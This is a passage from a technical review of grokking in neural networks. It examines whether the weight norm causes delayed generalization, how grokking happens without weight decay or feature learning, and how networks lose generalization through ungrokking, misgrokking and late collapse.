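The L1 norm can fall while the L2 norm rises. For example, changing the weights from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 0, 0) lowers the L1 norm from 4 to 3 but raises the L2 norm from 2 to 3. A penalty that concentrates a network's weights in a few places can therefore increase the L2 norm.

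Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under a general penalty of strength β, a network that has fitted its training data needs on the order of 1/(ηβ) further steps to bring the penalized quantity close to its minimum among solutions that fit. The theorem assumes that the training loss is steep enough near the starting weights for the network to fit the data without its weights moving far. If the solution with the smallest penalty generalizes, the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/(ηβ). The 1/(ηλ) rule for weight decay is then one case of this scaling, so observing it isn't evidence that the L2 norm is special.

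A sparse recovery experiment shows that the L2 norm can fall without the model finding the correct solution. A linear model had to find 100 coefficients, only 5 of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements first and found the correct coefficients much later. With only an L2 penalty and large starting coefficients, the test error dropped suddenly as the norm fell, but the model never found the correct coefficients. The L2 penalty shrank the coefficients without setting the unnecessary ones to zero.

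In Lyu and colleagues' sparse task, by contrast, ordinary weight decay did recover a rule that used three of 100,000 coordinates. Their network pairs its weights, so a small L2 norm of the weights means a small sum of absolute coefficients, whereas in the linear model the weights are themselves the coefficients. Notsawo and colleagues also report grokking with large starting weights and a small L2 penalty when each coefficient is a product of more than two weights. Whether a small L2 norm favours generalization therefore depends on the network's structure.

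These experiments show that the L2 norm doesn't always fall during grokking. They don't test whether a higher L2 norm would have slowed grokking, because the researchers never varied the norm separately from the penalty. The norm could rise during generalization and still affect when generalization happens.

### Networks matched for norm

Another approach is to give two networks the same weight norm and test whether they still generalize at different times. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, did this with sparse subnetworks. They trained a dense network until it fully generalized, then selected a subset of its connections and reset them to their initial values. They call this subnetwork a grokked ticket, after the "lottery ticket" idea that large networks contain small ones that train well.

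A subnetwork has a smaller norm than the full network because it has fewer weights. Minegishi and colleagues therefore compared the subnetwork with two dense networks, one scaled down to its initial L2 norm and the other to its initial L1 norm. The subnetwork generalized much sooner than either. They conclude that the delay comes from the time needed to find a good structure, and that weight norm is not enough to explain grokking.

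The result is good evidence that two networks with the same initial norm can grok at very different times, but the researchers matched norms only at the start, so it is weak evidence against an effect of the norm during training. In Truong and colleagues' network, a single change to the norm faded, so starting a dense network with a smaller norm might have had little lasting effect. The subnetwork also had an unusual advantage because its connections came from a network that had already found the solution.

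In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) matched the norm throughout training. They think grokking occurs after the last hidden layer's activity concentrates into fewer directions. They measure this with spectral entropy, which is 1 when activity is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along one. In all ten runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, spectral entropy fell before the network generalized.

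To slow the concentration, they replaced each example's hidden vector with a mixture of 90% of that vector and 10% of another example's. In the norm-matched version, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the path it took in unmodified runs:

| Condition | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, norm matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

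Networks whose weight norms followed the same path grokked about 8,300 steps apart on average, so the weight norm alone doesn't determine the timing. The true gap is probably slightly larger, because the average leaves out two runs that hadn't grokked after 50,000 steps.

The experiment doesn't establish the team's further claim that the concentration of activity, rather than the norm, is the main cause of the delay. As the researchers acknowledge, mixing activity between examples may slow training for other reasons, including changes to the gradients and to AdamW's running averages. Matching the norm also added about 3,200 steps to the delay from mixing alone. This could be chance, because the groups had different numbers of seeds, or changing the norm could have affected the timing.

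A fall in spectral entropy isn't enough for generalization either. In a network without attention trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but the network did not generalize in 80,000 steps. The network without attention in the held-norm experiments, which had the same lead author, did grok at p = 41. Neither paper explains the difference, which makes it harder to know how far either result extends.

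The transformer runs are also evidence against the norm as a general predictor. The norm rose and then levelled off before the networks generalized, even with λ = 1. Across 1,436 measurements taken before grokking, a fitted curve based on the norm explained only 7% of the variation in the time left until grokking, while entropy explained 38%. Subtracting the entropy typical at grokking raised the latter figure to 51%, but that version has an unfair advantage because it uses information from the outcome.

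### Digits and film reviews

Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the initial weights to produce grokking in image and text classification, so these tasks offer another test of whether the norm is the cause. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) reports grokking on MNIST and IMDb outside the expected range of norms, even without weight decay and while the norm was rising. Golechha concluded that weight norms correlate with grokking but do not cause it.

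The range of weight norms expected to produce generalization depends on the loss function. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues found a broader Goldilocks zone with cross-entropy than with squared error, so the same norm can be inside the zone for cross-entropy and outside it for squared error. Still, a network that generalizes while its norm rises contradicts the idea that the norm must first fall to a critical value.

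Golechha's conclusion that the norm isn't a cause is too strong. The held-norm experiments show that a network can generalize at many norms but takes longer to do so when its norm is higher. Observing the norms at which grokking occurs can't rule out this effect on timing.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes other signals of grokking that Golechha proposed, including the share of inactive neurons, how evenly the sizes of the weights are spread, and how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights. A sharp drop in the evenness of the weights' sizes, for example, may indicate generalization. Like the norm, these signals are measured during training, so they could predict grokking without causing it.

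Other MNIST results support the weight norm as the cause. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that in runs with cross-entropy, α = 100 and only 200 examples, generalization came entirely from the shrinking norm, even with an optimizer meant to speed up feature learning. The researchers still argue, based on their other experiments, that the norm isn't necessary in every case.

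The delay on MNIST may also be a different phenomenon from the one in modular addition. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that when a fresh output layer was trained on the network's features at various times in the MNIST setup of Liu and colleagues, its accuracy fell before grokking, which means the features were getting worse. The network's own output layer was overfitting those features, and final test accuracy reached only about 80%. With standard initial weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared. If this analysis is right, the MNIST delay comes from a badly fitted output layer rather than from features that have yet to improve, and evidence about the weight norm from MNIST may not apply to arithmetic.

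### Which claims the experiments support

| Experiment | Does the norm predict grokking? | Does changing the norm change the delay? | Is a particular norm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, addition with a held norm | Yes, for a fixed task size and λ | Yes, up to 19-fold | No, apart from a possible minimum |
| The same, attention with layer normalization | Only the last matrix's norm | Weakly, at most twofold | No sign of one |
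| The same, sparse parity | Only for a fixed amount of data | Yes, as weaker or stronger decay does | No sign of one |
| Lyle and colleagues, rescaled weights | Not tested | Not separated from the effective learning rate | No fall in the norm required |
| Notsawo and colleagues, other penalties | No, the L2 norm can rise | Not tested | No fall in the norm required |
| Minegishi and colleagues, sparse subnetworks | The initial norm alone doesn't | Not tested during training | Not tested |
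| Truong and colleagues, mixed activity | Poorly | Not tested directly | Not tested |
| Golechha, MNIST and IMDb | No | Not tested | No |

Several groups, using different kinds of network, have found evidence that grokking does not require a particular weight norm. The strongest evidence that the norm changes the delay before generalization comes from one group's experiments on small networks without layer normalization, and an independent replication would be valuable. The norm predicts grokking well only when the task, architecture and type of regularization stay the same.

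## Delayed generalization without weight decay or without feature learning

Networks can grok at many weight norms, and some grok while the norm rises, so they may not need weight decay. Most accounts of grokking still give weight decay a central role, and Kumar and colleagues describe grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training. There are counterexamples to the strong versions of these accounts, which claim that a network cannot grok without weight decay and that grokking always involves a change of features.

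### Modular arithmetic with plain gradient descent

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with squared error, full-batch gradient descent and no regularization, and it grokked. The hidden units can simply square their inputs, which suits the task. If a unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, the square of the result contains the product

2 cos(wa) cos(wb) = cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b))

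The first term on the right depends only on the sum, as in the rotation algorithm, and the unwanted terms can cancel across units. Gromov gave explicit weights that produce the correct answer for every pair in any task of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p. Trained networks learned weights close to these with or without regularization. They also grokked on products of the form g₁(a) · g₂(b), for which Gromov found no explicit weights.

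Regularization and adaptive optimizers helped the networks generalize after fewer passes through the data and from a smaller share of the table. So in this network, the delay occurs even without weight decay, and weight decay shortens it.

The use of squared error is important because the best-understood reason for generalizing without decay applies only to cross-entropy and similar losses.

### How cross-entropy favours wide margins

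When a network classifies a training example correctly and the correct answer's logit exceeds the others by a margin q, the cross-entropy loss on that example is roughly proportional to e^(−q). This loss is never zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. Two examples with margins of 5 and 10 have losses that differ by a factor of about 150. If the margins double to 10 and 20, the factor becomes about 22,000. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margin, and training turns the weights towards directions that increase that margin.

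Lyu and colleagues cite earlier theorems showing that gradient descent on homogeneous networks approaches KKT points of the margin problem even without weight decay. This tendency is called implicit margin maximization. Weak weight decay leads to the same kind of point, so removing it affects the speed of training more than the kind of solution it reaches.

Without weight decay, convergence is much slower. For a linear classifier, the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only as log log t / log t, where t is the training time. This ratio is 0.19 at t = 10⁶ and still 0.02 at t = 10^100. This is consistent with the behaviour of Lyu and colleagues' addition network without decay, which began to generalize only at a time of about 10^100 and then improved without a sharp jump.

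Adam probably shortens the delay before generalization because it normalizes the gradient, which keeps the steps large even when the loss is tiny. That may be why Power and colleagues' division network grokked within a million steps without weight decay. Another possible explanation is the "slingshot mechanism" of Thilak and colleagues, a cyclic behaviour of the last layer's norm under adaptive optimizers.

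### Rounding errors in the softmax

A network trained without weight decay can also fail to generalize for a purely numerical reason. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes the absence of grokking without regularization to floating-point errors, according to *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026). Prieto and colleagues call this failure Softmax Collapse.

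The softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. If there are 113 answers and the right one's output exceeds each of the others by q, this sum is (1 + 112e^(−q)) times the right answer's exponential. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once q passes a value between about 17 and 21, depending on the order of the additions, the computed loss is exactly zero. The gradient with respect to the right answer's output is then also zero, and the gradients with respect to the wrong answers' outputs are tiny.

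Weight decay can prevent this stall by limiting the outputs. In the earlier example of two circuits with λ = 0.01, the output settled between 8.6 and 10, well below the level at which an ordinary 32-bit softmax stalls training. In Lyu and colleagues' run without decay, the loss should fall roughly as the reciprocal of time, so the lead was around 230 when test accuracy began to rise. A 32-bit softmax would have stalled that network long before then.

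A model trained without weight decay can therefore fail to grok because of numerical error or too short a run, as well as because of its training dynamics. Numerical error or a short run could explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without regularization.

### Regression and the remaining training error

Squared error gives the outputs fixed targets, so there is no margin to widen. Boursier and colleagues accept that classifiers can grok without weight decay but doubt that regression models can. Gromov's networks and Kumar and colleagues' polynomial runs conflict with that doubt.

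Much of the conflict comes from Boursier and colleagues' definition of grokking, under which a model groks if two limits lead to different solutions. In one limit, training time goes to infinity before the weight decay λ goes to zero, and in the other, λ goes to zero first. Weight decay is therefore part of the definition.

In experiments, however, people usually judge the fit by training accuracy or by a low training loss, and a network can meet either standard long before it converges. Suppose the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. A network that outputs 0.2 for the right answer and 0 for the rest has perfect training accuracy, but its squared error is still 64% of the error of a network that outputs all zeros. Training can keep changing the weights for a long time as it reduces the remaining error.

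Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyzed this situation in a model simple enough to solve. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input contains a core feature, εy, which gives the label exactly but is weak, and d random "nuisance" features z that have nothing to do with the label. The model is

f(x) = uv · (εy) + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

The core coefficient g = εuv has to grow to 1. If there are fewer nuisance features than training examples n, the nuisance features can fit most of the training labels but not all of them. They leave a fraction of about 1 − d/n of the squared error. This remainder is what makes g grow, on a timescale of

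ℓ = 1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

In one of their experiments, n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, so ℓ = 500. If g starts at 0.01, the nuisance weights start at zero and there is no weight decay, the model gets over 99% of its training labels right by time 100. The theory then gives approximately these values:

| Time | Core coefficient g | Training loss (0.5 at the start) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.043 | 51% |
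| 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.021 | 57% |
| 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.008 | 69% |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 91% |
| 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.00005 | 100% |

Judged by accuracy, this is grokking without weight decay. But the training loss keeps falling while test accuracy improves, so in Boursier and colleagues' terms the model has not finished the first phase.

The case with more nuisance features than examples supports Boursier and colleagues. The nuisance features fit every label exactly, so no error is left to strengthen a weak core feature, and test accuracy stays at 50%. For noise-free gradient descent with squared error, late generalization without weight decay therefore depends on a training loss that is low but not zero.

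Weight decay delays generalization in this model, though it speeds it up in transformers. The generalizing solution needs uv = 100, which means a squared weight norm of about 200, whereas the memorizing solution has a squared norm of about 11. With λ = 0.0001, the predicted time to reach 95% test accuracy rises from about 3,100 to about 3,900. With λ = 0.001, Gning and Dohmatob's theory predicts that the model never reaches 95%, and it didn't in their experiment. Even λ = 0.00001 prevented grokking when d was 395, close to the number of examples, and the signal was very weak.

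The memorizing solution is thus more efficient in this model, and training leaves it only because it fits the labels less well than the generalizing solution. Varma and colleagues assume that both circuits fit the training data, so their theory doesn't cover this case. The model shows that this can happen in a network with a weak core feature, but it isn't evidence that modular addition works this way.

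### Noise in place of weight decay

In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues use a result from Li and colleagues to describe another regression case without weight decay, in which the model does fit its training targets exactly. The model again has pairs of weights that give coefficients uᵢ² − vᵢ², and the true rule uses only a few inputs. Training uses one example at a time and adds a fresh random number to the target at every step.

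With a small learning rate η, the model fits the noise-free targets after slightly more than 1/η steps but predicts new inputs badly. After a number of steps on the order of 1/η², it still fits those targets, and its test error approaches zero as training continues. For η = 0.001, these two stages occur after a few thousand and a few million steps.

The noise keeps pushing the weights off the set of solutions, and they drift along it towards solutions where the loss is less curved. In this model, the total curvature at a solution is about four times the squared weight norm, so the drift lowers the norm, roughly as weight decay would. Varma and colleagues suggested that some implicit regularization could replace weight decay, and this is a clear example. Boursier and colleagues' statement therefore needs a second qualification, that training contains no such noise.

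### Late generalization in a linear model

Grokking can occur without a transition from lazy to rich training. Musat's single-example model generalized late although its features were fixed, and Xu and colleagues prove that ridge regression, which is linear regression with a weight decay penalty, can also generalize late.

Their model has m fixed features and n training examples, with m larger than n. Its starting weights are random, with standard deviation α (ν in the paper). The weights split into two parts:

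- The first part lies in the directions that the training inputs span. Each step of gradient descent corrects it, so the training error falls quickly.
- The second part lies in the remaining directions. It has no effect on the training outputs, so only weight decay changes it, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. Until it has shrunk, it adds random errors to predictions on new inputs.

For random Gaussian features, Xu and colleagues derive bounds on the number of steps until the model fits the training set and until it generalizes:

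steps to fit ≤ n ln(14mα²/E) / (2ηΛ)

steps to generalize ≥ ln((m − n)α²/(8mE)) / (2.02ηλ)

Here E is the squared error that counts as success, and Λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the feature matrix ΦᵀΦ, where the rows of Φ are the training examples. Λ determines how fast the model learns along the slowest direction that the data constrains. With the researchers' default values (n = 100, m = 1,000, α = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and E = 0.01), Λ is about 0.47. The model then fits the training data within about 1,500 steps and can't generalize before about 12,000. Reducing λ tenfold raises the minimum time to generalize to about 120,000 steps without changing the limit on fitting time. The times measured in their experiments followed the same trends.

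Without weight decay, the second part of this linear model's weights would never shrink, so the model would never generalize. Gromov's network, however, grokked without weight decay.

Making the initialization scale α ten times as large adds about 23,000 steps to the bound on generalization time but only about 500 to the bound on fitting time. The 23,000 steps are almost exactly (1/(ηλ)) ln 10, the extra delay that Lyu and colleagues' (1/λ) log α rule predicts for the switch from lazy to rich training. A delay that grows as log α is therefore no better evidence of a change in features than a delay proportional to 1/λ.

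Xu and colleagues describe their result as the first end-to-end proof of grokking. The proof covers the early fit to the training data, a period of poor generalization that weaker weight decay can make arbitrarily long, and eventual generalization. A more general version of the theorem applies to any fixed, bounded features and any target that a linear model on those features can represent, provided n and m are large enough and λ is small enough.

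In the default experiment, however, the model has little to learn. The inputs are scaled so that the average squared target is only 0.001, a tenth of the error that counts as success, so a model that always output zero would pass. Generalizing here means removing the effect of the random starting weights, which does cause a delay but is much easier than discovering a rule. When all features are equally strong, the theorem's condition on n appears to allow only similarly loose error thresholds. Harder cases need a few features that carry most of the variation.

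Xu and colleagues also froze the random hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network and trained only its output weights, so the features could not change. The target was a single ReLU neuron. The training loss again fell well before the test loss, and weaker weight decay lengthened the delay. A larger initialization scale did not noticeably lengthen the delay, but it raised the test loss while the network was overfitting.

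Linear regression, which involves no feature learning, can show delayed generalization without weight decay. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2024) studied the case where there are about as many features as examples. The training inputs then barely vary in some directions, so errors in those directions add almost nothing to the training loss, and gradient descent corrects them last. New inputs vary more in those directions, so the same errors add much more to the test loss. Xu and colleagues note that the analysis is not a formal proof.

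### Models other than neural networks

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) looked for grokking in models other than neural networks. They trained a linear regression on two points and used the sign of its output as the class. Its inputs were a number x and three distractors, x², x³ and sin(100x). They started the weight on x at 0.0005 and the other three weights at 0.9. Validation accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about 20 to 1,000 passes through the data and had nearly caught up by about 2,000, although it didn't reach 100% in every run. The model did not grok without weight decay.

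The researchers acknowledge that this needed a very specific setup. The unusual starting weights have the same effect as the random ones in Xu and colleagues' model, because in both cases training has to remove a bad starting point that the data barely constrains.

Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian process classifiers on two tasks. A Gaussian process predicts a new label from the labels of similar training inputs, and a kernel measures the similarity. Training adjusted the kernel's amplitude and its lengthscale, which determines how fast similarity falls with distance. In the harder task, the label depended on 3 of 40 input dimensions and the other 37 were random noise. The classifiers did not grok when the researchers removed the term that penalizes complexity.

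These classifiers are weaker counterexamples than the linear model because adjusting a lengthscale changes the kernel itself. They show that grokking doesn't require a neural network, but not that it can happen with fixed features. The same is true of recursive feature machines, kernel methods that learn features without gradient descent. Xu and colleagues report that Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found that these machines grok modular arithmetic.

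Miller and colleagues propose that grokking may be possible in any model whose training balances error against complexity. They don't claim that every case needs a complexity penalty, and Gromov's network had no explicit one.

### Lazy and rich training as an explanation

The transition from lazy to rich training is therefore one way to produce grokking and cannot serve as its definition. In each of these models, the training error barely depends on some part of the weights that matters a great deal for new inputs, and that part changes slowly. In a lazy network, it is the features. In ridge regression, it is the leftover random weights, and in Gning and Dohmatob's model, the core coefficient. (That model does change its kernel, because u and v multiply each other, but they do not identify its two phases with a lazy and a rich regime.)

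Whether features have to change depends on the task. For modular addition they probably do, at least with ordinary amounts of data. Gning and Dohmatob cite work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) that establishes limits on what fixed-kernel predictors can do on this task, and trained networks do develop features suited to the sum. In a task where the initial features are already good enough, a late improvement can come from shrinking weights alone. The accuracy curves look alike in both cases, so distinguishing feature learning from weight shrinkage requires measuring the kernel or the features during training.

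The theory of the lazy-to-rich case is also less complete. Xu and colleagues write that no one has rigorously proved that this transition produces grokking. They tried to prove it for a two-layer network whose target is always zero, with only the hidden layer trained. They showed that each neuron stays close to its starting weights, but could not show that the network keeps predicting badly, because many small changes can together produce the right output.

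## How a network loses generalization it has already reached

A network that predicts unseen data well can lose that ability with further training, even while it still gets every training example right. Researchers have reported three versions of this reversal, which have different causes:

| | What changes | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrokking | The experimenter removes most of the training set | Drives the reversal, but its strength hardly affects the final accuracy |
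| Misgrokking | Nothing; the lazy phase ends | Causes the reversal |
| Late collapse | Nothing; training continues for millions of steps | Weakens the reversal |

### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues used circuit efficiency to predict ungrokking before they looked for it. If an experimenter shrinks the training set below the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient way to fit the remaining examples, so weight decay should push the network back towards memorizing.

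In the earlier example with λ = 0.01, the generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of 1 for an output of 1. If memorizing the remaining pairs needs only 0.5 for the same output, the lowest total loss is 0.055 for the generalizing circuit and 0.029 for the memorizing one, although both get every remaining pair right. At the generalizing circuit's best output, one more unit of output lowers the cross-entropy by 0.005. Producing that unit with the memorizing circuit adds only 0.0025 to the penalty, so that circuit grows.

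To test the prediction, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on the whole addition table for p = 113 until it got every pair right. They then continued training on a small random subset and measured the final accuracy on the pairs left out. They repeated this for many subset sizes and several strengths of weight decay. (A network that trains on the whole table has no unseen pairs, so strictly speaking it never groks. It does learn the generalizing circuit.)

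Final test accuracy falls steeply from near 100% to near zero as the subset shrinks, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincide. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), with ten random seeds for each size. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy was poor for the smallest subsets and only partial for some intermediate ones.

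In the efficiency account, stronger weight decay speeds up the switch but doesn't cause more forgetting. One might have expected otherwise, so the match between the curves is good evidence for the account. However, any account in which weight decay leads to the smallest weights that fit the training set makes roughly the same prediction. The experiment therefore supports the role of the weight norm more strongly than it supports the idea of two separate circuits.

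Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, where they trained for 100,000 steps on each subset. For most of these tasks, the drop came at the same subset size for every λ. The time limit may explain some of the exceptions. With their usual learning rate of 0.001, the timescale 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 steps at λ = 1 but 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01, so a network with weak decay could still be partway through the switch when training stopped. Alternatively, the critical size may depend on λ in some tasks.

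### Forgetting without new data

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Varma and colleagues treat ungrokking as a special case that allows more precise predictions.

Catastrophic forgetting usually happens when a network trains on new examples, and the updates that fit them overwrite weights the old skill needed. In ungrokking, the network already gets the remaining examples right, so the weight penalty drives the change. The theory also predicts a threshold in training set size. Removing a few hundred pairs from a large training set should do no harm, but removing the same number near the critical size can destroy generalization.

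Without weight decay, neither circuit is penalized, so the basic theory predicts that the network keeps its generalizing circuit on any subset of the data. In practice, a network trained with cross-entropy might still ungrok, because the slow widening of margins also favours efficient solutions, but perhaps too slowly to see in an ordinary run. With squared error and an exact fit, full-batch gradient descent would not move the weights.

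One could test this by shrinking the training set of a network that grokked without weight decay. A second network would have to keep all its data as a control, because networks trained without decay can lose accuracy for other reasons, as happened in the late-collapse runs.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Its test accuracy would then rise long after it fitted the training set, but level off partway. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory permits it but doesn't guarantee it, because the network might instead end up using only one circuit, depending on how the parameter norm grows with the output.

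Semi-grokking is hard to produce because the time to generalize rises extremely fast as the training set shrinks, the critical size differs between random seeds, and a small shift in the balance between the circuits changes the accuracy a lot. The researchers therefore trained 200 networks from random starting weights, with ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that some seeds would have closely matched circuits.

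At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. One of them finished at 83% test accuracy after several temporary spikes. Many others stayed near an intermediate test accuracy for millions of steps, or paused at several levels, before generalizing fully.

A run with 1,532 pairs shows how long these pauses can last:

- After 8 million steps, test accuracy rose to about 55%, where it stayed for 10 million steps.
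- After 18 million steps, the weight norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%.
- After 32 million steps, the test loss rose again, which the researchers couldn't explain.

They suspect that more efficient versions of the generalizing algorithm take longer to learn, and that each jump happens when the network learns a better version. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training. If so, some or all of the six clear cases were unfinished runs, and the evidence for a permanent mixture is weaker than six cases would suggest.

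The ungrokking runs give better evidence for mixtures. The ratio of the generalizing circuit's output to the memorizing circuit's rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as subset size increased across runs. The balance between the circuits therefore changes smoothly, even though accuracy drops steeply.

This range also says something about κ, which sets how fast a circuit's norm grows with its output. When κ is below 2, the theorem on mixtures gives

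output ratio = (P_mem / P_gen)^(2κ/(2−κ))

At κ = 1.2, the exponent is 3, so a millionfold change in the output ratio requires a hundredfold change in the relative norms. That is implausible when the largest subset has fewer than four times as many pairs as the smallest. At κ = 1.8, the exponent is 18, and about a 2.2-fold change is enough. If the theorem applies, the effective κ in these transformers is probably just below 2. This inference is rough because the measured outputs are biased towards the generalizing circuit.

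### Dependence on training history

The outcome seems to depend on a network's starting point as well as on the efficiencies of the two circuits. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, a network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalized ended at about 70% with only 800–1,000. A network thus seems to need more data to find the generalizing solution than to keep it.

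In all the ungrokking runs, the network that started from the generalizing solution ended with a lower training loss than a network that started from random weights. The randomly started networks had therefore either settled on worse solutions than the best available or not finished training, so 800–1,000 pairs is probably closer to the point where the best circuits are equally efficient.

The comparison is rough, though. The figure of 2,000 comes from a single run, and the run with 1,532 pairs eventually reached 100%, so 2,000 isn't a threshold for random starts. More training or different seeds might narrow the gap.

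Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an "oversimplified concept" because initialization and training history also affect which circuits a network finds. For example, given the same 1,200 or so training pairs and the same λ, a network that once trained on the whole table would probably keep most of its accuracy, while a network starting from random weights might memorize without generalizing for tens of millions of steps.

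### Misgrokking

In misgrokking, weight decay moves a network from a solution that generalizes to one that doesn't, while the training set stays the same. Lyu and colleagues had produced grokking with a sparse task, whose true rule used three coordinates and so suited the solution that training reaches after the lazy phase. To produce misgrokking, they built a task that suits the lazy solution instead.

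Each input starts as a list z of random numbers from a normal distribution. A hidden direction w* of length 1 determines the label, which is the sign of z · w*. The researchers then move the input away from the boundary between the classes:

x = z + 12.5 × sign(z · w*) × w*

The gap of width 25 between the two classes gives the true rule a large L2 margin. A network with paired weights, trained on 32 examples separated by this gap, fitted the training set and reached 100% test accuracy. After much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

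A rough calculation shows why, assuming the inputs have 100,000 coordinates as in the sparse task. The lazy solution is again roughly the sum of the labelled inputs. All 32 examples are shifted along the same hidden direction, so the shifts add up while the random parts mostly don't. On a new input, the shifts contribute at least about 5,300 towards the right answer against noise of about 1,800, for roughly 99.9% accuracy.

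The sparse solution that weight decay favours after the lazy phase generally needs at most 32 nonzero coefficients for 32 examples. But the hidden direction is spread over all 100,000 coordinates and shifts a typical coordinate by only about 0.04, compared with a random spread of 1. So few coordinates can match the 32 labels by chance, but they contain almost no information about the label of a new input.

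The true rule is also the least efficient of the three solutions. For a margin of 1, it needs a squared weight norm of about 20, while the sum of labelled examples needs about 4.5 and the sparse solution needs even less. More examples would make the chance matches harder to find, so misgrokking might disappear with a much larger training set. It resembles ungrokking in that the training set is small enough for a solution that generalizes badly to have a smaller norm than one that generalizes well. In misgrokking, however, the network reached the good solution first only because large initial weights kept it in the lazy regime.

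This is one constructed example, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens on ordinary tasks. It does show that the pull towards small weights has no built-in connection to generalization. Stopping early would have preserved generalization in this example but prevented it in the sparse task.

### Late collapse

Networks can also lose generalization after very long training when weight decay is zero. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, call this "anti-grokking". They repeated Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiment with α = 8, but trained for 10 million steps with no weight decay. They used AdamW with η = 0.0005.

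Test accuracy began to climb after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million steps. It then fell to about 50% by the end of the run, while training accuracy stayed at 100% and the weight norm kept growing. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped only slightly after its peak and then stayed close to it for the rest of the run.

A weight decay of λ = 0.01 is tiny by the standards of grokking experiments, but the run lasts 10 million steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.0005, decay acts on a timescale of 1/(ηλ) = 200,000 steps, so about 45 such periods pass between the peak and the end of the run.

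In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, the same two researchers added a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% in the grokked phase and 68% in the late phase, again with perfect training accuracy. They also repeated the MNIST run at α = 4. Average test accuracy fell from 89% to 62%, and the decline began after about 500,000 steps.

The late networks have lost a large part of their generalization, but they still predict many unseen examples correctly. Their accuracy is far above chance, which is 10% on MNIST and below 1% on addition modulo 113, so the abstract overstates these declines in calling them a collapse "back to chance".

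*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports the same pattern in a GPT-2-style transformer. The model learned facts about 2,000 invented entities and had to combine pairs of facts to answer two-step questions. It first memorized the training questions, then learned to answer unseen ones, and later got substantially worse at those.

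The circuit-efficiency theory does not predict this loss of generalization. Prakash and Martin point out that the theory relies on weight decay and that ungrokking requires a smaller training set, whereas here the training set stays the same and the main MNIST runs use no weight decay. Numerical failure of the softmax is also an unlikely cause on MNIST, since those runs used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic.

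The optimizer may be the cause. Adam can keep the weights moving when the training loss is almost zero, and without weight decay nothing pulls them back toward zero. This would fit both the growing norm and the protective effect of weak decay. Repeating the MNIST run with plain gradient descent would be a simple test of this.

### The proposed spectral diagnosis

Prakash and Martin look for signs of the collapse in the weights alone, without using any data. Their main signal, the "correlation trap", comes from the following procedure:

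1. Take a layer's weight matrix W and shuffle its entries at random. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, divided by a fixed constant.
3. Compare them with the range that random matrix theory gives for a matrix of independent, well-behaved entries, known as the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.
4. Count every eigenvalue well above the top of that range as a trap.

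Shuffling removes any learned pattern, so a trap has to come from the sizes of the weights, usually because a few are far larger than the rest. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* proves that, in a large matrix, a single weight is enough to create a trap if its absolute value exceeds σ(√M + √N), where σ is the spread of the other weights and M and N are the matrix's dimensions. The first layer of the MNIST network is 200 by 784, so the limit is about 7 if the other weights keep their initial spread of about 0.165 at α = 8. In the late phase, one weight in that layer reached −14.8.

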